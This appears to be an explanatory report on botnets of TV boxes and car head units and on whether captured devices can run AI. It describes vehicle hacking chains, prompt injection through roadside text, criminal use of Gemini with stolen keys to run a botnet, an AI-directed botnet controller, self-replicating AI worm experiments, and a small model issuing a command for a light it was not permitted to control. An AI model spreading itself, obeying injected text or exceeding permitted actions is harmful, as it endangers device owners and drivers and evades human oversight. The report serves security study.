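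Google has also acted against proxy sellers. It seized IPIDEA's domains in January, as Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026) describes, and in July it worked with the FBI and others against NetNut. Google believes the July action took millions of devices away from NetNut. After the January seizure, however, it saw proxy companies with damaged networks buy capacity from competitors and keep selling.

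### Are captured devices running AI?

Fuyao's boxes already run an AI model that their owners know nothing about. One of the apps contains YOLOv8s, an object-detection model trained to find 12 kinds of item on a web page, including advertisements and search boxes. The app uses the model when it can't find an advertisement from the page's structure. The standard YOLOv8s has about 11 million weights, compared with three billion in a typical phone-sized language model. Falé also found code for asking GPT-4o, a language model, where to click. The developers seem to have abandoned that code, and GPT-4o would have run on Microsoft's cloud service, not on the boxes.

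Abel and colleagues, writing about BadBox 2.0, and Synthient and Unit 42, writing about Kimwolf, describe no language models on captured devices. TuxBot's developer did use a language model to help write its code, and the model left several bugs in it.

Flare's *Mycelium Framework* describes an advertisement for a botnet system that would sort infected machines by their processors, their access to AI services and any language models already installed on them. The operator could then assign each machine suitable work, such as AI inference or password cracking. Flare calls this the first AI-as-a-service botnet ever witnessed. The advertisement is good evidence that somebody sees a market for captured AI computing, but weaker evidence that infected machines are supplying it. The system also looks for company login details and open browser sessions, which an attacker is more likely to find on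 a PC than on a TV box.

The large botnets show that criminals can capture millions of consumer devices and install new software on them at will, but not that the devices would be much use for AI. Relaying traffic and joining a denial-of-service flood mainly require an internet connection, so a slow processor is good enough. Falé thinks Fuyao stops its advertising work when the television is on because it would interfere with streaming. If so, browsing web pages and finding the advertisements on them is already a noticeable load for one of these boxes.

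## What is different about vehicles?

A captured vehicle could injure people, which a captured TV box can hardly do. But when researchers found criminals controlling car computers in 2026, the criminals were using them like TV boxes, to relay internet traffic and click on advertisements. Researchers have turned the steering wheel of a moving car over the internet, but they had to get through several of the car's computers because the one that runs the screen and apps doesn't operate the steering.

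### The computers in a car

A basic car has at least 30 electronic control units, each a small computer with its own job, and a luxury car may have 100, according to Trend Micro's *Driving Security Into Connected Cars*. The table lists the computers that matter most to an attacker, including the carmaker's servers.

| Part | What it does | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Head unit | Runs the screen, navigation, music and apps | The car's location, microphone and internet connection |
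| Telematics unit | Exchanges data such as speed and location with the maker over the mobile network | A way into the car from a distance |
| Driver-assistance computer | Interprets cameras and radar, then requests steering or braking | The ability to make such requests |
| Controllers for the brakes, steering and engine | Operate the machinery | Direct influence on driving |
| Gateway | Passes permitted messages between the car's internal networks | A path from the head unit to the controllers |
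| Maker's servers | Send updates and remote commands | Access to every connected car of that make |

Many of these computers exchange messages over the Controller Area Network (CAN). A standard CAN message consists of an identifier, which shows what the message is about, and up to eight bytes of data. Every computer on the same stretch of network receives it, and basic CAN includes no proof of which computer sent it. For example, the driver-assistance computer might send a message requesting a slight left turn to keep the car in its lane. If an attacker's program sends an identical message, the steering controller can't tell the two apart.

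Car makers have several ways to limit this. The gateway should block steering messages from the head unit's side. The steering controller can reject a request that makes no sense, such as a self-parking manoeuvre at motorway speed. Some makers also add a cryptographic code to important messages. The attacker is also limited to what the car's electronics can control, so no message can steer a car that has no motor for turning the wheel.

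### The malware in DoFun head units

In June 2026, Kaspersky's researchers noticed an Android app called JarService that had no user interface and was not disguised as legitimate software. They traced it to head units running software from DoFun, a Chinese company. According to Help Net Security's *Android car head units infected with proxy botnet malware*, DoFun supplies software for aftermarket units, which people add to cars they already own. Kaspersky's *The invisible passenger in your car*, published that August, describes this as the first documented case of malware reaching head units by a route specific to them.

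The infection worked like this:

1. DoFun's units come with TWCore, a legitimate system app that collects usage data and installs updates. A server sends TWCore a message listing apps to download. One setting in the message lets TWCore install apps that the unit never had before.
2. The attackers used this function to install JarService. The driver didn't have to click on anything.
3. JarService unpacked a second program, which sent details of the unit to the attackers' server and fetched a third.
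4. The third program contacted the attackers every 90 minutes by default to ask for work. It could open web pages, click on advertisements, or download and run any other code.
5. The attackers used it to install a module called zhima, which relays other people's internet traffic through the car's connection.

In every case Kaspersky observed, TWCore had installed the malware. The JarService files were on the same web domain that sends TWCore its instructions. Their folders were dated November 2024, June 2025 and June 2026, so the operation may have run for 19 months before anyone noticed. Kaspersky also recovered seven versions of the third program and eight of zhima, which suggests someone was maintaining them. Kaspersky doesn't explain how the attackers were able to use DoFun's update channel. The evidence is consistent with a break-in at the company, a dishonest insider or a dishonest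 supplier.

Kaspersky attributes the malware with high confidence to MoYu, one of the groups behind BadBox 2.0. A label in the car malware led the researchers to an app on TV boxes with a similar component named AdmoyuService, and the servers overlapped with ones MoYu uses. A team at Nokia independently found zhima on TV boxes around the same time. Kaspersky also found what appears to be zhima's control panel, with links to two companies that sell residential proxies, and believes both are connected to MoYu.

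DoFun told Kaspersky that it had fixed the problem. Closing the route wouldn't by itself remove JarService from cars that already had it, and Kaspersky doesn't say how many units were infected. eSecurity Planet's *Android Car Systems Infected With Malware Through Software Updates* notes that the findings concern particular head units, not Android Auto or Android-powered cars in general. The FBI had already warned in 2025 that BadBox 2.0 was targeting aftermarket car systems, as Antoniuk reports.

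A head unit is a reasonable choice for a proxy business. Many have a SIM card slot and so their own internet connection. Kaspersky thinks they usually hold nothing else an attacker would want, since hardly anyone uses one for banking.

### From the screen to the steering

ThaiCERT's *Malware Hijacks Android Car Head Units* (2026) notes that the DoFun malware was for advertising fraud and proxy traffic, not for controlling vehicles. Its operators could still have sent the units other code, and some head units control certain vehicle functions. To affect the driving, that code would probably have needed more privileges than an ordinary app has, a connection to the car's internal network and a way past the gateway. The attackers would also have had to know which messages each car model uses, and people fit aftermarket units to many models.

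Researchers have done this in several demonstrations, including one on a Jeep Cherokee. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over the car remotely and disabled its transmission and brakes, as TechYes' *Jeep hackers at it again* recounts. They could turn the steering wheel only while the car was in reverse. A year later they could turn it at highway speed and also apply the parking brake, but only with a laptop plugged into the diagnostic port inside the car.

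In 2025, researchers at the security company PCAutomotive remotely steered a moving 2020 Nissan Leaf, according to SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025). They attacked the car through its infotainment system's Bluetooth connection, then set up a link over the mobile network that let them reconnect at any time. An attacker would need to be near the car only for the initial Bluetooth attack and could work from anywhere after that.

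A researcher using a laptop remotely yanked the steering wheel of a Nissan Leaf while two colleagues rode in the car, according to *Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf’s Steering Remotely* (Glon, 2025). He also tracked the car, sounded the horn, folded the mirrors, and recorded his colleagues' conversation and played it back to them through the speakers. *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (Centro, 2025) adds that the attack gave no control of the throttle or brakes.

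The Nissan attack took three researchers more than a year and relied on 11 flaws, by CyberInsider's count. After taking over the head unit, they still had to take over a second controller and exploit weak filtering at the gateway. They practised on a test bench built largely from eBay and junkyard parts, so they did not need much money. PCAutomotive began reporting the flaws in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024. When asked about the research in 2025, Nissan declined to give details of its countermeasures, so owners cannot judge whether their cars are safe.

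An attacker may not need to be near the car. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *God Mode On* (2025) describes a remote attack through the modem in some vehicles' head units that gave complete control of the unit. The researchers used it to run the video game Doom on the dashboard, which is much less dangerous than controlling the brakes.

### One server, many cars

The Jeep and Leaf teams each attacked one car, but Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) describes an audit in which researchers found a way into all of one unnamed manufacturer's connected vehicles. They started with a wiki that one of the manufacturer's contractors had left open to the internet. Through a previously unknown flaw in the wiki, they got a list of users with scrambled passwords, some weak enough to guess. The guessed passwords let them into the contractor's task tracker, where they found a file of scrambled passwords for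 one of the manufacturer's telematics servers.

A badly configured firewall exposed other internal servers. The researchers got into one with a password they had already obtained and found a second contractor's credentials, which gave them full control of the telematics system. That system included a command for sending new firmware to cars. They used the command to put altered firmware on a telematics unit, and from there reached the CAN network, the engine and the transmission.

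Kaspersky says that an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while someone was driving. It reports gaining the access, but doesn't describe trying either on a moving car. This is still the most worrying of the demonstrations, because one contractor's weak passwords put a whole fleet at risk, whereas the Leaf's flaws had to be exploited car by car. The malware on DoFun's units also arrived through an update channel, which is the one way into a car that the maker can't simply remove.

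Accessories can give an attacker more direct access to a car's machinery than a head unit does. UC San Diego's *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* estimates that more than two million vehicles have a vulnerable dealer-installed alarm. Installers splice these alarms into the door locks, immobiliser, CAN network and ignition. According to UC San Diego's announcement of the research, a thief within Bluetooth range could unlock the doors and then start the car with locksmiths' tools. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerabilities in Car Anti-Theft Device* (2026) quotes an account in which the attacker can also disable the ignition and strand the driver. Some owners don't know they have the alarm, because the dealer fitted it and nobody activated it.

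Contestants at a hacking competition in Tokyo in January 2026 demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws in vehicle equipment such as chargers and infotainment systems, according to Trend Micro's *Discovering critical vulnerabilities across connected vehicles, EV chargers, and automotive systems*. Techtime's *Model Poisoning and AI Manipulation* reports that Upstream, which sells vehicle security, recorded 494 public incidents in the car and transport industry in 2025, nearly double the year before. But 44% of them involved ransomware, which mostly locks up companies' computers, so the total is a poor guide to how often anyone interferes with a car, let alone one in motion.

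### What AI adds

All of these attacks would work on a car with no AI in it. If a car uses AI to decide what to do from camera images, attackers can also cause it to make driving mistakes without breaking into it.

UC Santa Cruz (2026) describes CHAI, an attack that puts misleading text where a vehicle's camera will see it. It is much like prompt injection that works on phone assistants, except that the text is in the street. The researchers tested it on GPT-4o and InternVL, two general-purpose models that can interpret images. It succeeded in up to 95.5% of tests in which a drone had to follow an object, 81.8% of those with driverless cars and 68.1% of those in which a drone had to choose where to land.

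The drone tests ran in simulators. The driving tests used photographs of real roads and a small robotic car that drove itself around the corridors of a university building. A full-sized car usually combines many camera frames, and often radar, before it acts, so a wrong answer about one photograph does not show that the car would crash. The results also apply most directly to vehicles in which a language model chooses the action. Many driver-assistance systems use narrower models that would not respond to written instructions, although specially designed stickers can still make these models misread a sign.

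Attackers can train AI of their own too. A study in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to learn how to steer a drone off course with false readings from its gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation. Suppose the drone is hovering level and the attacker makes the gyroscope report a rotation of one degree per second. The autopilot cancels this by rotating the drone one degree per second the other way. After two seconds the drone is tilted by two degrees, but its software still calculates that it is level. The tilt makes it accelerate sideways at about

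9.8 m/s² × tan 2° ≈ 0.34 m/s²

and the software can detect the mistake only when the slower GPS readings stop matching its calculations. The trained program brought drones to within 10 metres of a chosen point in over 85% of attempts, got past a leading anomaly detector, and also worked on real drones. The study assumes that the attacker can already inject false readings and watch the drone from outside. Getting that far may be the harder part.

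Voice assistants in cars are a more speculative danger, inferred from the tests on phones, which didn't involve cars. If a driver lets an assistant read messages aloud and open windows or change the route, an instruction hidden in a message might misdirect it as it would on a phone. The harm would depend on what the assistant controls. It could help a thief if it can unlock the doors, but could do little more than annoy the driver if it controls only the air conditioning.

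Cars' long service lives are another security concern. Semiconductor Engineering mentions devices that makers expect to stay in the field for a decade or more, and many cars last longer. A car sold in 2026 with a fast driver-assistance computer may still have it in 2036, perhaps with no further security updates. Small models will probably have improved a good deal by then, so an attacker could run a better one on the same chip. However, the magazine reports that carmakers have put significant resources into securing safety-critical systems, and have done so more consistently than makers of other connected devices have secured their small language models.

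### Could an AI worm make cars crash?

The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* (April 2026) argued that cyber failures become physical ones once AI controls machines. The Jeep and Leaf cases support this. In October 2026, a security expert warned in Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* that AI worms could threaten cars and drones, but this is conjecture.

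The experiments behind such warnings concern machines other than vehicles. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested their worm on a network of servers, workstations and connected devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, discuss cheap equipment such as smart ovens and TV boxes. A worm that reached a car's head unit would have to do everything the Leaf team did from that point on, and do it again for each car design with different electronics.

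AI might make that work much faster. If an agent could find a path from the screen to the steering in a few days instead of a year, attackers could target many more models. Zhou and Freeman report that a model with nine billion weights got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware, which is some evidence that AI can adapt to different devices. But getting a model to run on a device is much easier than getting steering messages past a gateway. A worm working without supervision would also have to experiment on cars in use, not on a test bench as the Leaf team could, and a failed attempt might set off warning lights or leave the car unable to start.

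Estimates of the likely harm are also missing. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published threat models explain how AI's hacking abilities would harm society, and its own model covers worms that damage data. An estimate for cars would need to include how many cars share a flaw, how many of those have steering or brakes that a message can operate, and how often a driver could regain control.

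Someone who wanted to endanger many cars at once would probably do better to attack the maker's servers than to use a worm. A worm has to find and break into each car, while the servers are already connected to all of them. An attacker could do this with or without AI. The MoYu group has good reason not to interfere with driving, because it makes money from a head unit only as long as the driver suspects nothing. An extortionist or a hostile government, though, might want drivers to notice.

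## How much AI can captured devices run, and is it worth an attacker's while?

Captured devices can run useful AI, but for most criminals it isn't worth the trouble yet. Fifteen cheap TV boxes working together can run a fairly capable language model, but they take more than three seconds to write each word. Recent phones and laptops are much faster but harder to capture in bulk. A criminal who wants AI can instead steal access to someone's account with an AI company. The operators of two botnets that researchers described in 2026 used models in data centres.

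### Memory and speed

The memory that a model needs follows from a simple rule:

bytes = weights × bits per weight / 8

At four bits per weight, a model with one billion weights takes up 0.5 gigabytes of memory, one with nine billion takes up 4.5, and one with 26 billion takes up 13. A TV box with 4 gigabytes of memory can hold the one-billion-weight model and perhaps one a few times larger, since Android needs part of the memory. The text the model is processing also takes up memory, and longer texts take up more.

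As in the phone example earlier, fetching the weights again for every token limits the speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed / bytes fetched per token

Cai and colleagues measured memory speeds of 57 to 60 gigabytes a second for the main and graphics processors of recent phones, and 39.7 for the NPU. A model with seven billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so it can generate at most 17 tokens a second on the main processor and 11 on the NPU.

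Some models, including Apple's larger one, get around this limit by using only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, every layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In *Millie 2*, Krause (2026) adapted such a model, with 177 billion weights, to run on an iPhone 18 Pro. The compressed model takes up 56.3 gigabytes, more than the phone's 12 gigabytes of memory, but each token uses only about 6.7 billion weights.

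Krause's program keeps most of the experts in flash storage. It predicts which ones the next layer will need and starts fetching them while the current layer is still running. It also favours experts that are already in memory, which in a simulation cut the typical number of fetches per layer from five to one. The phone generated 14.1 tokens a second. In a test of 70 web tasks, an agent completed 45 using the model on the phone and 43 using the uncompressed original on a server.

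A shortage of memory is therefore no longer a firm limit for a device with plenty of fast storage. But an attacker would have to get 56 gigabytes onto the phone, which takes two and a half hours at 50 megabits a second, and the owner might notice the lost space. A cheap TV box may not have that much storage.

### Splitting a model across machines

When no single device can hold a model, an operator can divide its layers among several. The first box runs the first few layers and sends its result, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the second box, which runs the next few. The last box produces a token and sends it back to the first. Each token depends on the one before, so the first box can't start on the next token of an answer until the last box has finished. Splitting makes the model fit, but it doesn't make a single answer any faster. With n boxes, the time for one token is

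t = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ + n × d

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the calculation times of the boxes and d is the delay in sending a message from one to the next.

If 15 boxes are in 15 different homes and each message takes 50 milliseconds, the messages alone take 0.75 seconds per token. The group could therefore write at most about 1.3 tokens a second, however fast its chips are.

The operator could instead divide every layer, so that all the boxes work on it at the same time. This shortens the calculation, but the boxes must then combine their results, typically twice per layer. A model with 30 layers would need 60 exchanges for each token, and at 50 milliseconds per exchange that adds three seconds of waiting. Data centres can split models this way because their machines are metres apart and have very fast links.

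### Fifteen TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic split a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each, for their October 2026 study of self-spreading AI. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and ran one piece of the model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together, the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

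At that speed, 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, take 43 minutes. The boxes cost about $825 in total, enough to buy a much faster laptop. Still, the test showed that the kind of hardware common in botnets can run a model of this size, which had been in doubt.

Captured boxes would be slower than these, because the researchers networked their boxes themselves, whereas the boxes in a botnet are in different homes, often in different countries. At 0.39 tokens a second, each token takes 2.6 seconds. Adding 0.75 seconds for messages between homes would reduce the speed to about 0.3 tokens a second, assuming that the model is split by layers and that message delays in the test were negligible. Home routers also block most incoming connections, so the boxes might have to send their messages through a relay server, which would add further delay and which the authorities could seize.

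Owners also switch boxes off. If each box is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, all 15 are available only 46% of the time:

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

An operator could keep spare boxes ready, each holding a copy of part of the model, but the spares would do no other useful work.

### A small model on one board

Saxton tried the opposite approach, with a model small enough for one cheap machine. The machine was a single-board computer that had 4 gigabytes of memory and already controlled the lights in Saxton's house. The model, a version of Gemma 3 with one billion weights, came as a 768-megabyte file. The file is larger than the 500 megabytes the rule gives, probably because "four-bit" files usually keep some weights at higher precision.

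The board processed about 37 input tokens a second and generated about 13. It warmed from 54 to 68 degrees without slowing down, and kept doing its normal job. Generating 13 tokens a second means fetching about 10 gigabytes of weights a second, roughly a sixth of the rate a good phone can reach.

Saxton gave the model six prompts and marked the answers on eight checks written in advance. It passed six of the checks. It kept its answers to two sentences, avoided brand names and ended with "OK", as instructed. It wrote a correct command to set the kitchen light to 40%, and turned "about a third" into 33 for the hall light, though it added formatting that the instructions had forbidden. Saxton also asked for the garage light, which wasn't one of the three devices the model was allowed to control. It should have refused, but it wrote a command to switch the light on. The command had no effect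 because Saxton hadn't connected the model to any real lights.

A version with four billion weights might have done better, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes and the board had only 3 free. The test used six prompts on one evening, which is enough to measure speed but far too few to measure reliability.

How much such mistakes matter to an attacker depends on the job. A model that writes short scam messages or sorts stolen emails by topic can get some of them wrong and still be useful, but a break-in needs many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right three times in four will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 6% of the time.

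### Phones and laptops

A single newer device can replace hundreds of TV boxes. Krause's 177-billion-weight model wrote 20 tokens a second on an M5 MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory. Matching that speed with Anthropic's setup would take about 51 groups of 15 boxes, or 770 boxes, running a smaller model. *Phase Matters* (2026) reports that a phone ran a model with half a billion weights at 113 tokens a second on its NPU and 95 on its main processor.

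| Device | Weights in the model | Tokens written per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 TV boxes, 4 GB each | 26 billion | 0.39 | Zhou and Freeman, cited by Saxton |
| Single-board computer, 4 GB | 1 billion | About 13 | Saxton |
| Phone chip, using the NPU | 0.5 billion | 113 | *Phase Matters* |
| Recent phones, 16 GB | 1 to 7 billion | Up to 70 | Cai and colleagues |
| REDMAGIC 12 Pro phone, 16 GB | 177 billion | 9.6 | Krause |
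| iPhone 18 Pro, 12 GB | 177 billion | 14.1 | Krause |
| M5 MacBook Air, 24 GB | 177 billion | 20 | Krause |

Most of these speeds were measured over short runs, and devices slow down as they heat up. Krause's iPhone averaged 13.7 tokens a second over the first 512 tokens of a long run but 8.8 over all 8,192. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) found that a Galaxy S24 Ultra lost 15% of its peak speed under steady use. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a Raspberry Pi running a model on its main processor began to slow down after about 15 minutes, falling from around 5.8 to 4.4 tokens a second. With an NPU attached, the same board stayed almost 30 degrees cooler and hardly slowed down.

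An assistant that carries out tasks can spend longer reading than writing, because it may have to read thousands of tokens of web pages, files and error messages before writing each short command. Saxton's board would need almost two minutes to read 4,000 tokens. A phone's NPU could read them in a few seconds with a small model, but Krause's iPhone read only about 61 tokens a second with the much larger model and a very long document already in memory.

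A phone's battery also limits how much an attacker can do unnoticed. Krause's iPhone produced 29,001 tokens in an hour of continuous writing, and its battery fell from 75% to 40%, a drop few owners would miss. A small model used sparingly would be harder to notice. *An Empirical Study of On-Device Translation for Real-Time Live-Stream Chat* (2026) measured 0.1 joules per token for Gemma 3 with one billion weights, and lists the capacity of an iPhone 16 Pro Max battery as 65,376 joules. At that rate, an attacker generating 10,000 tokens a day would use about 1.5% of a full charge daily. If the phone did this while charging overnight, the owner would probably never know.

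### A million boxes against a few servers

Large botnets contain millions of devices, so slow boxes might still add up to something. A million boxes make about 66,700 groups of 15. If every group matched Anthropic's test, they would write about 26,000 tokens a second in total:

1,000,000 / 15 × 0.39 ≈ 26,000

A small part of a data centre can match this. A server's graphics processor can read up to about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, which is enough to read all 13 gigabytes of the model around 230 times. Each reading can add a token to many users' answers at once, because they all use the same weights. With 100 answers at a time, one processor could in principle generate 23,000 tokens a second. Other limits would lower that figure in practice, but a server usually holds eight such processors, and each would have to generate only 3,250 tokens a second for the server to match the million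 boxes.

Anthropic's comparison, which uses computing power instead of output, is more favourable to the boxes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with over two million devices, would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s. The H100 is a data-centre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 40 of them fill five servers. By this measure, a million boxes equal about 20 H100s.

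Much of the difference arises because boxes that take turns within a group are idle most of the time. An operator could send 15 requests through the group at once, with each box working on a different one. In the ideal case, the million boxes would then generate 390,000 tokens a second, though each answer would still take just as long.

Small models avoid the waiting because each box can run one by itself. If a million boxes each ran a one-billion-weight model as fast as Saxton's board did, they would generate 13 million tokens a second, 500 times as many as in groups of 15 taking one request at a time. But the model makes mistakes, such as trying to switch on garage lights that don't exist, and it isn't clear what criminals would do with so much text, since they can already send scam messages in very large numbers.

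### What the computing is worth

A criminal who already controls the boxes has to weigh AI against other ways of using them. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, forty of them cost $2,880 a day. A botnet of two million devices with the same computing power would therefore be worth at most $2,880 a day as an AI server, or about 0.14 cents per device. Falé's estimate for advertising fraud on the Fuyao boxes was $1.25 per device per day, almost 900 times as much. Even if that estimate is far too high, advertising fraud would pay much more than AI.

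A higher price for computing wouldn't close the gap soon. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing will get more expensive as AI improves, because better models bring in more money on the same chip. If an H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, Patel reckons, it should rent for over $250,000 a year. At that price, the computing power of two million captured devices would be worth $10 million a year, which is only $5 per device, or 1.4 cents a day.

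These sums use the price of ordinary computing, but captured computing might be worth more to a criminal. The criminal buys no hardware, and the devices' owners pay for the electricity. If 15 boxes draw 5 watts each, generating a million tokens takes about 53 kilowatt-hours. That would cost around $11 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so running AI this way would make little sense for anyone paying for the power. Captured boxes also have no provider that can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account.

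But a criminal can avoid refusals without captured devices by running an open-weight model without safeguards on a rented server or a good laptop. The server company may cut off a customer after complaints, but it doesn't normally read the prompts. A botnet's particular advantage is that no single company or court order can stop the computing. This matters most to someone who expects determined efforts to shut them down, since a person running an ordinary fraud can usually open another account.

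### What attackers use now

The best record of a criminal working with AI comes from *Six Minutes to Compromise*, by Trend Micro's TrendAI. It analyses 200 logs of sessions between Google's Gemini and a Russian-speaking man known as bandcampro, from 19 March to 21 April 2026. Gemini wrote 89% of the text in the logs. Among other crimes, bandcampro controlled eight computers in a dental clinic. He would ask in Russian which machines were online or what files were on a doctor's computer, and Gemini would send the commands.

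When security software began blocking the botnet's connections, its operator had Gemini move the botnet to a new command server, which was running six minutes later. The title makes the move sound quicker than it was. It took two hours and 40 minutes for all the captured computers to come back, though much of that was a long break by the operator. Even so, the 15 TV boxes couldn't have kept up with Gemini, because in six minutes they would have generated only about 140 tokens, or one short paragraph.

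Gemini ran in Google's data centres, and bandcampro apparently didn't pay for it. He used 73 Gemini API keys that were probably stolen, according to Lyons (2026). An API key is a code that lets a program use an online service at the account holder's expense. Lyons describes the keys as bandcampro's only "real cost". If Google cancelled one, he could switch to another.

Google's safeguards sometimes got in his way. As Trend Micro reported earlier, he had told Gemini that he was an authorised security tester, and the tool stored this as a fact and reloaded it at the start of every session. But when he asked for a program that would scan a network and infect as many machines as possible, Gemini refused, even for a test. According to the logs, when he couldn't get round a refusal, he gave up and moved on to something else. A model of his own with the safeguards removed might have tried to write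 the program, but he seems to have preferred a more capable model even though it sometimes refused.

The other botnet, ToxNetV2, consists of Linux machines with 64-bit Arm processors, the type found in phones and many TV boxes. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026, explains that the same program can act as an ordinary bot or as the controller. Only the controller uses AI. It sends GLM-5.2, a language model, information about its own machine and the botnet, such as memory use and the number of bots. It then turns some of the model's suggestions into actions, which can include running commands, changing files and logging in to other machines.

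The AI's suggestions with serious effects wait in a queue until the operator approves them. One command runs the whole queue, so the operator could approve everything without reading it. Some minor actions, such as writing to a log, can happen automatically. In the terms used earlier, a person still directs this botnet, although the AI proposes what to do.

ToxNetV2 is especially informative because its developer could have run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on machines the botnet controlled, but instead had the controller contact a copy hosted by Nvidia. Nvidia could cut off this access, but the bots would keep scanning and attacking without it. A botnet of any size needs only one copy of the model for guidance, so there is little reason to spread the model across thousands of slow machines.

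Two cases can't rule out that someone is running language models on captured devices, and logs of a hosted service are easier to get than evidence from a device in someone's home. But researchers regularly analyze malware, and a model file of several hundred megabytes would be hard to miss. The closest example so far is the Mycelium advertisement. Its seller's plan to sort captured machines by processor makes sense, because a few hundred gaming PCs would be worth more for AI than a great many TV boxes.

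Running AI on captured devices could become more worthwhile for attackers if AI companies got much better at spotting stolen keys and criminal customers, or if models small enough to run on one device became good enough for jobs that now need Gemini. A program that spreads without an operator would also benefit much more from using whatever hardware it lands on, however slow, because it would have nobody to pay its bills or replace a cancelled key.

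## Can an AI program spread itself from device to device?

An AI program can spread itself from device to device in a laboratory. In 2026, three research teams reported programs that moved from one machine to the next and started working copies there without human help. All three teams had left the machines easy to break into. Two of the experiments relied on data-centre graphics processors. In the third, which imitated Android devices, the model controlling the program ran on a separate server. None of the teams produced a program that spreads across cheap home devices and runs its AI model entirely on them.

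### What one round of copying takes

An AI worm has two main parts: a language model, and a much smaller program, which engineers call a harness, that passes information to the model and carries out the commands it writes. To spread, the worm has to complete five steps:

1. Find another machine that it can reach.
2. Gain enough access to run programs there.
3. Get the model's weights onto the machine, by copying them across or downloading them from a public site.
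4. Install software that suits the machine's processor and memory, start the model and check that it answers.
5. Start a new copy of the harness with the original instructions, so that the new copy begins again at step 1.

Ordinary worms don't need the third step, which can take a long time. A model with eight billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes at four bits per weight, and a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second needs about 53 minutes to send it. At that speed, the 119-gigabyte model in one of the experiments would take more than 26 hours.

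A language model has an advantage at the fourth step because it can read an error message and try something else. A conventional worm follows fixed instructions, so it fails if a driver is missing or the processor is an unexpected type.

Researchers first tested these abilities separately. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, tests models on 201 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of where they are stored, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. The UK's AI Security Institute, which published the test in 2025, found that seven leading models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep their access, and that none could do everything. The institute added that a model that passed every component might still fail to combine them.

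*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) had already made the stronger claim that two AI systems had copied themselves without human help. But the systems didn't have to break into anything, so the result is little evidence of whether they could.

"Self-replicating" has two other meanings in AI research, and neither involves a model moving between devices. One refers to text that tricks an AI email assistant into forwarding it to other people's assistants. The other refers to models that produce new models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes tiny models, with about 1.2 million weights, that do this inside a sealed software box. Each parent produces a program that trains its offspring from scratch, and the box prevents the parent from copying its own model file.

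### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, described a worm that worked out a separate attack for each machine it targeted. They built a network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and connected devices. They planted at least one weakness in each machine, and none ran security software. The worm started on one attacking machine, with no information about the others, and ran for seven days without human help. The team repeated this 15 times.

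On average, the worm identified weaknesses in 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4. The paper says it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 out of 31.3, the share of machines with identified weaknesses that the worm took over. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations, with each generation made by the one before it.

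The researchers used an unmodified open-weight language model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Earlier studies had mostly found such models too weak for this work. Guan and colleagues put much of their effort into the harness, which broke the attack into phases, kept notes, supplied technical guidance when relevant and made the model abandon approaches that kept failing.

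The model was still clumsy. Only 44% of attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, and in two-thirds of the failures it had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code. The worm made up for this by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 82% of the time:

1 − 0.56³ ≈ 0.82

Attempts on a difficult machine aren't really independent, which helps to explain why about ten machines per run escaped.

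Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy of itself 88% of the time. The researchers had given the model ready-made tools for packaging and launching the worm, because it kept making mistakes when it wrote its own installation commands. With these tools, the model only had to handle whatever went wrong.

Most of the captured machines never ran the language model. In the design, a machine without a suitable graphics processor runs only the harness, which sends prompts to a captured machine that has one. This is how the worm could spread to weak devices. A captured camera, for example, cannot run the model, but it can give the worm a way to reach other machines. If one graphics processor goes offline, the harness sends its prompts to another.

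In the main experiments, however, Guan and colleagues didn't have enough processors to run the worm's model on captured machines. Instead, all the copies sent their questions to a shared pool that stood in for those machines. In a separate test on machines with graphics processors, the worm got its own model running in 22 of 32 attempts. The shared pool probably made the worm spread faster than it would have if it had started with a single processor.

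The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model's training ended. The researchers added three machines with flaws from April and May 2026 and let the model read public information about the flaws. The worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts. Owners therefore can't assume that a new flaw is harmless until a criminal writes a tool to exploit it, which increases the risk to devices that get patches months late or never.

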